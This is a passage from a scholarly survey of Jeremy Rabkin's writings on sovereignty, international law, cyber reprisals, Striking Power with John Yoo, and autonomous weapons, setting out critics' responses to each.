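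The US government has instead made the connection between trade and labor standards that Rabkin feared. Brazil's complaint at the same November meeting covers a 12.5 percent American duty that followed a US investigation into forced labor. Rabkin's principle allows the duty because American officials impose it under an American statute, though who imposes it may make little difference to a Brazilian exporter.

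### Nagel and Yoo on delegation and cooperation

The philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed *Law Without Nations?* in "The Need for Nations," an article in The New Republic. He called the book "readable and persuasive" and agreed that the world lacks the common allegiance a global legislature would need, but unlike Rabkin, he regretted this. He also asked why a treaty couldn't hand some decisions to an international body without creating a world government. The members of the European Union have done that. They let common institutions make some of their law, but they enforce it themselves and can leave.

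Rabkin answers that a government has only the powers its constitution gives it, so it cannot use a treaty to replace the constitution. He complains that the European Union was built by "mere treaty". This is a good objection to governments that give away power without asking anybody, but Ireland amended its constitution by referendum before it joined in 1973, and Germany amended its own in 1992 to allow further transfers of power. A country can also take the powers back, as Britain did when it left in 2020. Delegation through a constitutional amendment seems consistent with Rabkin's principle, so he would have to argue that it was unwise rather than illegitimate.

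Nagel also defended the International Criminal Court. Rabkin objected that the court could override an amnesty that had helped a country move from dictatorship to democracy, and could try Americans without a jury even if the United States never joined. Nagel thought the risk was small because the judges would be committed to the rule of law and their disagreements would stay within limits acceptable to Western democracies.

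Rabkin's essay in The National Interest gets one of the court's rules wrong. He wrote that the court could act whenever a victim came from a member country, but its jurisdiction is based on where the crime happened or the nationality of the accused. An American soldier accused of a war crime in a member country could still face trial. In 2020 the court's appeals judges authorized an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American forces and the CIA, and the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor. Her successor set aside the American part of the investigation the next year. Rabkin had predicted that the court would either avoid confronting a great power or get into "troubling confrontations" with one, and it did both. The episode suggests Nagel was too confident, although no American has stood trial there.

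John Yoo, Rabkin's later co-author, was a friendlier critic of *The Case for Sovereignty*. His review, "The S Word", is listed on his Claremont Review of Books author page, *John Yoo*. Yoo praised Rabkin's knowledge of constitutional history but thought he underrated what the United States gains from cooperation. He compared globalization to the growth of a national economy before the New Deal, arguing that cross-border problems create a demand for international rules. He wanted legal doctrines that would let the United States take part without violating its Constitution.

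Yoo's criticism is fair to the book's emphasis but less fair to Rabkin's whole position, which includes support for trade agreements and military alliances. Yoo offered his own doctrines in *Taming Globalization* (2012), written with the law professor Julian Ku, including that courts should normally not apply a treaty as domestic law until Congress passes a statute to carry it out. Rabkin, reviewing the book for Engage, liked many of the proposals but complained that procedures are not enough without an account of what sovereignty is for. If the people are sovereign, he asked, why can't they delegate lawmaking to foreign bodies "as Europeans have done"? Nagel had asked him much the same question, and Rabkin does not answer it in the review.

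### Europe, the United Nations and the tone of the books

Andrew Moravcsik (2006), a political scientist at Princeton, was much harsher about *The Case for Sovereignty* in *The threat from Europe*, a review for the British magazine Prospect. He found it absurd to treat European support for international law as a great danger to America. He also accused Rabkin of inconsistency, because NATO and trade agreements limit what a government may do, yet Rabkin seemed to object only to rules that the left likes, such as those on human rights and the environment. Moravcsik concluded that Rabkin really feared other Americans who did not share his libertarian politics.

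The charge of inconsistency is partly right. The WTO's appeals system broke Rabkin's rule against letting an international body add to what a treaty requires, yet he was willing to accept it. But he did not simply follow conservative opinion. In his 1999 talk, he was alarmed that NATO governments had let the alliance's secretary general decide when to start bombing Yugoslavia.

Moravcsik's argument about Europe is stronger. European governments cannot force international standards on the United States. American judges would have to adopt them, which Rabkin called the "greatest danger". This repeats his 1989 complaint, with foreign opinion in place of the advocacy group's reading of a statute. But Rabkin's evidence was weak. One of his main examples is Atkins v. Virginia (2002), which barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and the passage he cites is a footnote.

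In *Defending the S-Word*, a review for the Israeli journal *Azure*, Pomerance (2007) supported Rabkin on nearly everything. She wrote that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to abolish other countries' sovereignty and that independent states stopped them, though Europeans blame sovereignty for their past wars. She also endorsed his account of the United Nations. Its peacekeepers stood by during the massacre of some eight thousand people at Srebrenica in 1995 and the far larger genocide in Rwanda in 1994. Rabkin called the criminal tribunals that the Security Council set up for both conflicts "a substitute for action".

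These failures show that a threatened people should not rely on the United Nations. They are weaker evidence for relying on sovereign states, because powerful countries were free to intervene in Rwanda without the Security Council and chose not to. Mazel, who admired *The Case for Sovereignty*, also noted that an argument based on how badly international institutions work gets weaker whenever they improve. Rabkin's constitutional argument doesn't have this problem, since it would apply to an efficient United Nations too.

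Pomerance found Rabkin's bluntness refreshing, while Nagel disliked his "relentless tone of contempt" for people who disagreed with him. Nagel objected especially to Rabkin's repeated references to the Holocaust. Rabkin wrote that the failure of Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica should not have surprised anyone, since the Dutch had relied on international law in 1940 and later let the Germans take away their Jewish neighbors. The 2005 article contains more such remarks, including a reference to the "passive, submissive peoples of Western Europe". Nagel pointed out that the Serbs had fought the Nazis fiercely, which has no bearing on how to judge the Serbs who murdered Muslims at Srebrenica.

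## From naval warfare to Striking Power

In his books on sovereignty, Rabkin argued that states keep their promises mainly because other states can retaliate when they don't. At George Mason, he applied this idea to the law of armed conflict, which governs how countries fight and is separate from the rules on whether they may go to war. A country that is lawfully defending itself can therefore still commit war crimes.

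The most detailed treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians under occupation. The Protocol also restricts what an army may attack. Its "Basic Rule" requires each side to direct its operations only against military targets. All other buildings, equipment and installations, such as a bakery, are civilian objects and may not be attacked. To count as a military target, an object has to contribute effectively to military action, and destroying or disabling it has to bring a definite military advantage. A barracks qualifies, and a railway bridge may qualify while troop trains are using it. Even then, the attacker must hold off if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

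The Protocol also bans reprisals against civilians and civilian objects. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make an opponent stop breaking the law. If the enemy bombs a country's bakeries, that country may not bomb the enemy's bakeries in return. The ban removes the kind of retaliation that Rabkin thinks makes international law work, which helps explain why the treaty bothered him. The United States has never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its provisions as customary international law.

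### The argument from the sea

Jeremy Rabkin and Ariel Rabkin, a computer scientist, wrote *To Confront Cyber Threats, We Must Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* for the Hoover Institution at Stanford in 2012. They asked how the United States should answer foreign cyber attacks that are too serious to ignore but not worth a war.

The United Nations Charter recognizes a country's right to defend itself against an "armed attack", and lawyers had spent years arguing about whether a cyber attack could be one. The Rabkins thought the lawyers were missing the practical problem. The United States would hardly risk war with China over a cyber attack, but doing nothing would invite another. The Security Council would not punish the culprits either, since Russia and China, both active in this field, can veto its decisions. The Rabkins turned instead to older remedies short of war. The mildest is retorsion,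 an unfriendly but usually lawful act such as withdrawing trade benefits, and the most severe is reprisal.

They proposed responses of increasing severity. The United States might begin by breaking into a foreign government's network and leaving a mocking message, much as a navy sends ships to show the flag. Next it might knock some businesses' websites offline. A more severe attack might disrupt a country's banks or transport for hours or days. Nobody would die if credit cards stopped working, they wrote, but the government responsible would understand the warning. The severity of the response would depend partly on how sure American officials were about whom to blame, since attackers can route an attack through several continents.

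The higher rungs of the ladder are attacks on civilian businesses, which the Protocol protects. The Rabkins answered that this protection grew out of war on land. An invading army wants to take and hold territory, which is easier if the locals don't fight back. Armies therefore promised to spare civilians in return for their staying out of the fighting. Navies had no such bargain to make, because nobody lives on the sea. They fought largely by ruining the enemy's trade. A raider would board a merchant ship, check its nationality and, if it belonged to the enemy, seize the ship and its cargo as a prize. The customs of the sea protected the crew's lives but not the owner's property.

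The Rabkins argued that cyber attackers have much more in common with naval raiders than with invading armies. They hold no territory, rarely meet the people they harm and can do great economic damage without killing anyone. A government should therefore be free to retaliate against an enemy's economy, as navies once did, while taking care to spare civilian lives. The Rabkins even thought civilian targets could be safer than military ones, because an officer who suddenly loses contact with headquarters may assume the worst and, if he commands nuclear missiles, may fire them while he still can.

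They extended the comparison to privateers, private captains whom governments once licensed to capture enemy ships. They argued that a government could similarly encourage skilled civilian hackers, with enough official guidance to keep them from escalating the conflict. *Navigating Conflicts in Cyberspace* (Rabkin and Rabkin, 2014) repeated the argument and called for legal limits on cyber attacks, comparable to those enforced by prize courts, which used to decide whether a captured ship was a lawful prize.

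The comparison has gaps. A raider could inspect the ship in front of him, and a prize court could return one that he had taken by mistake. A computer virus can spread to neutral countries before anyone notices, and no court can reverse that. The Rabkins themselves explain why the old restraints at sea collapsed. Radio let merchant ships call for help, submarines had no room for captured crews, and in both world wars navies sank ships without warning. Because these restraints failed once technology made them inconvenient, they are not a very reassuring model for cyber warfare. The Protocol also already deals with the difference between land and sea. It leaves much of naval law alone, but its targeting rules cover naval warfare that affects civilian objects on land, such as bank computers.

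The Rabkins' argument about reprisals is stronger. They point out that several American allies, including Britain, France and Germany, ratified the Protocol with reservations on the subject. Under Britain's, which is the clearest, the government may respond to an enemy's serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or their property with measures that the Protocol would otherwise prohibit. It may do so only to make the enemy stop, after a formal warning and by a decision at the highest level. This supports the case for retaliation, but not for striking civilian property first.

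### How old is the rule?

Rabkin (2014), in *Anglo-American Dissent From the European Law of War*, disputed the claim that the Protocol's Basic Rule is ancient, arguing that no earlier treaty contained anything so sweeping. Defenders of the Protocol often make this claim, and the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty traces the rule to centuries of Western military practice. The commentary's earliest source, however, is an 1868 declaration against explosive bullets, whose purpose was to spare soldiers needless suffering. The Hague rules of 1907 banned the bombardment of undefended towns, which implies that an army could bombard defended ones. They also required commanders to spare hospitals, churches and monuments where possible, which implies that commanders owed ordinary houses less care.

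Rabkin traced the rule to writers in Napoleonic France, who claimed the authority of Rousseau, and to the German jurists who developed it later in the nineteenth century. The leading British and American jurists accepted humane limits on war but denied that those limits protected civilian property, and they defended the capture of merchant ships. In the world wars, the British and Americans defended their food blockade and their bombing of cities on similar grounds. Rabkin adds that Germany, which embraced the opposite theory most fully, fought far more brutally on land.

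Rabkin could be suspicious of the Red Cross's influence even on writers who shared his general outlook. One such writer agreed with him that activists and law professors undervalued military necessity, but complained in *Friendly Fire*, in the Jewish Review of Books, that Rabkin had wrongly accused him of basing the laws of war on a Red Cross study.

Rabkin's reading of the treaties is convincing, but a new rule can still be a good one, and governments that remembered the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo had reason to write it. His history also fits poorly with the gentler kind of war he wants. The blockades and the bombing of cities killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, so they are poor evidence that civilians stay safe when their property is open to attack.

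### The book with John Yoo

John Yoo, Rabkin's co-author on *Striking Power*, was already notorious among specialists in the law of war. The Federalist Society's *Striking Power* podcast page describes him as a former clerk to Justice Clarence Thomas who worked on terrorism at the Justice Department after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He is best known for drafting much of the legal advice behind the Bush administration's treatment of prisoners, including a 2002 memorandum that reserved the word "torture" for pain comparable to that of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the memorandum in 2004. Its ethics office later found that Yoo had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled that finding in 2010 and concluded that he had shown poor judgment instead.

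In *Striking Power*, Rabkin and Yoo (2017) argue that robots, cyber weapons and space weapons let governments coerce each other with much less killing. They think the law of war should aim to end conflicts quickly and with as little destruction as possible. A government should therefore "prefer an attack on civilian infrastructure instead of an attack on military facilities" when that takes less force and carries less risk of serious death and destruction. Civilians themselves would still not be targets, so an army could shut down a bank but not bomb the people who work there.

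The 2017 rule goes well beyond the 2012 essay, which was mainly about retaliating against a country that had attacked first. Under the rule, the enemy need not have broken any law. Rabkin and Yoo argue that governments already attack civilian infrastructure but won't admit it. They write that military lawyers "turned somersaults" to justify NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbian power stations, bridges and broadcasting towers.

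Rabkin and Yoo have a better argument about economic sanctions. *How Technology Is Revolutionizing War* (Rabkin and Yoo, 2017), an article adapted from the book, points out that sanctions punish entire populations. A drone or cyber attack might put the same pressure on a government more quickly and precisely. It is hard to see why a law meant to protect civilians should prefer the slower method if it hurts more of them. Still, refusing to trade with a country is different from attacking it, and most legal systems recognize that difference even when the losses are the same.

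Much of the evidence for precision comes from drones. In *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives*, Rabkin and Yoo (2017) cite an estimate that American strikes in Pakistan killed 2,789 militants and 158 civilians between 2006 and 2015. Other estimates of civilian deaths are much higher; the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization, counted at least 424 there. Rabkin and Yoo compare drones with the mass bombing of the Second World War and Vietnam, which makes drones look good. But the United States was never going to flatten Pakistani towns to kill a few al-Qaeda leaders, so the fairer comparison is with a commando raid or no strike at all.

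Rabkin and Yoo think officials have exaggerated the danger of an electronic Pearl Harbor. Their model for cyber weapons is Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges without directly injuring anyone. They also object to the Tallinn Manual, a guide to cyber warfare written by experts who met in Estonia under NATO's sponsorship. The Tallinn Manual treats many of the Protocol's targeting rules as customary law, and so as binding on the United States. Rabkin and Yoo answer that custom comes from what states openly do, and no state has yet openly fought a cyber war.

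Rabkin and Yoo are more cautious about space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and they read it as allowing everything else, so a country could disable an enemy's military satellite. But nuclear powers rely on satellites to warn them of an attack, so the two want countries to limit anti-satellite weapons voluntarily, and they support a narrow international ban on space weapons that strike the ground.

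### A day without credit cards

Suppose two countries are at war, and one hacks into the other's credit card network and shuts it down for a day. Shops lose sales and some people can't buy fuel, but nothing is physically damaged.

A lawyer applying Additional Protocol I would first ask whether this was an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence. Many would say it was not. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that a cyber operation must injure people or damage objects to count, and that a system that stops working is damaged only if somebody has to replace physical parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a broader view, under which disabling a system can be an attack even if nothing physically breaks. A lawyer who agreed with the Red Cross would then ask whether the network was a military target. An ordinary card network contributes little to military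 action, so shutting it down would be illegal. It would still be illegal if the enemy had done the same first, because of the ban on reprisals.

Under Rabkin and Yoo's rule, the lawyer would ask what the attacker would do otherwise. If the alternative was to bomb a radar station and kill ten conscripts, the attacker should shut down the card network, whether or not the army used it.

That result is attractive, but many lawyers think the Protocol already allows it. The new rule matters most when an operation does physical damage or puts lives at risk, and the credit card example involves neither.

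### Turning off the lights

Rabkin and Yoo describe cutting off a city's electricity as an "inconvenience" to a large number of civilians. Vincent Vitkowsky, a New York lawyer who chairs the Federalist Society's practice group on international and national security law, thought this badly understated the harm. In *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?* (2017), he wrote that in a blackout drivers crash at dark traffic lights, rescuers arrive too late and hospital patients are in danger. As he was writing, hospitals in Texas were evacuating infants from intensive care before Hurricane Harvey because a power cut might stop their respirators.

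These deaths matter under both rules. Under the Protocol, a cyber operation against the grid that is likely to kill people is an attack. It is legal only if the grid counts as a military target and the harm to civilians would not be excessive. Under Rabkin and Yoo's rule, a blackout likely to kill fifty patients is a worse choice than a raid likely to kill ten soldiers. Vitkowsky's objection therefore does not refute the rule, but it shows how easily officials could misapply it. They may know roughly how many soldiers are in a barracks, but not how many people in a city depend on a respirator at home. Under a flat ban on civilian targets, they usually don't have to estimate that number.

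His other objection is about escalation. Rabkin and Yoo assume that a precise weapon will have a precise political effect, so that an enemy who loses electricity for a day will take it as a limited warning. The enemy may instead take it as the start of an all-out war. Rabkin worried about this in 2012 when he advised against attacking military networks, but a commander could find a national blackout just as alarming.

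Cyber weapons can also spread beyond their targets. Vitkowsky gave Stuxnet and NotPetya as examples in a longer review, the Federalist Society's *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*. NotPetya struck Ukraine in June 2017, less than three months before *Striking Power* came out, then paralyzed companies in many other countries, including the shipping line Maersk. Vitkowsky still admired the book and thought it raised the right questions.

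Antonio Perez, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, was less friendly in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots* (2019). He accused Rabkin and Yoo of treating theoretical possibilities as certainties. He also doubted that machines could replace the large ground forces that deter other powers and stabilize countries after a war, and he feared that a government that no longer needed mass armies would have less reason to care what ordinary voters thought.

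Perez's most interesting point draws on Isabel Hull's study of the First World War. German lawyers argued that rules written for surface ships did not bind submarines, and that a short, harsh war was the most humane kind. British lawyers replied that the duty to save passengers and crew applied whatever the weapon. Perez thinks Rabkin and Yoo reason more like the Germans. This reverses the argument of *Anglo-American Dissent* but doesn't refute it, because the British could believe both that old rules covered new weapons and that those rules left civilian property open to capture.

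Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual, and Eric Jensen, both specialists in the law of war, offer a more general reply to books of this kind. Their Just Security article, *Law as “Friction”* (2026), argues that people who treat compliance with international law merely as a constraint misjudge its effects in war. Rabkin and Yoo write mostly about the options that the law closes off and say much less about what a country may gain by obeying it, such as the support of its allies.

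Yoo discussed the book with Vitkowsky on the Federalist Society's podcast, but neither Yoo nor Rabkin seems to have published a reply to Vitkowsky or Perez.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Three weeks before the book came out, the leaders of nearly 100 robotics and AI companies asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on. The leaders included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind (Conn, 2017, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*).

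Rabkin (2017), in *‘Killer Robots’ Can Make War Less Awful*, argued that human soldiers get tired and emotional and make mistakes that machines might avoid. He thought a ban on such weapons would be almost impossible to verify, because the technology that drives a car can also drive a tank. He also denied that killer robots would let presidents and generals escape responsibility, since people would still choose the robots' missions, targets and operating procedures.

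Rabkin is persuasive about verification but less so about responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who sends a robot on a lawful mission has probably committed no war crime if its software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. Rabkin suggested that lawsuits would encourage safer weapons, as they do with cars. But Congress has barred claims against the American government that arise from combat in wartime, so the children's families could not sue the government.

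Rabkin also contradicted himself about whether robots would make war more likely. He dismissed the worry, arguing that decisions about war depend on leaders rather than technology, but a few sentences later he praised robots for reducing the costs that discourage the United States from intervening abroad. Rabkin and Yoo are more candid in the National Review article, where they accept that governments may use force more readily when it becomes cheaper. They welcome this because they think the United States intervenes too little.

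*Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* compares killer robots with land mines, which already kill without a human decision to fire. The comparison is unfortunate, since most countries had by then joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. Perez offers a better example of what a human can add. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, disregarded protocol and correctly treated it as a false alarm.

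The debate over autonomous weapons has continued without Rabkin. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends them much as he did, on the ground that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians governs how people use a weapon rather than the weapon itself. *Programmed to Obey* (Shereshevsky and Shany, 2025) argues against them. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, UN consultations on the subject were still going on in May 2025, nearly eight years after the companies' letter. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims guns at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) notes that the law has not caught up on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person.

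Rabkin appears to have published nothing on autonomous weapons or AI since 2017. His articles for the Claremont Review of Books and the online magazine Law & Liberty have covered subjects such as constitutional interpretation, impeachment and the law of the sea.
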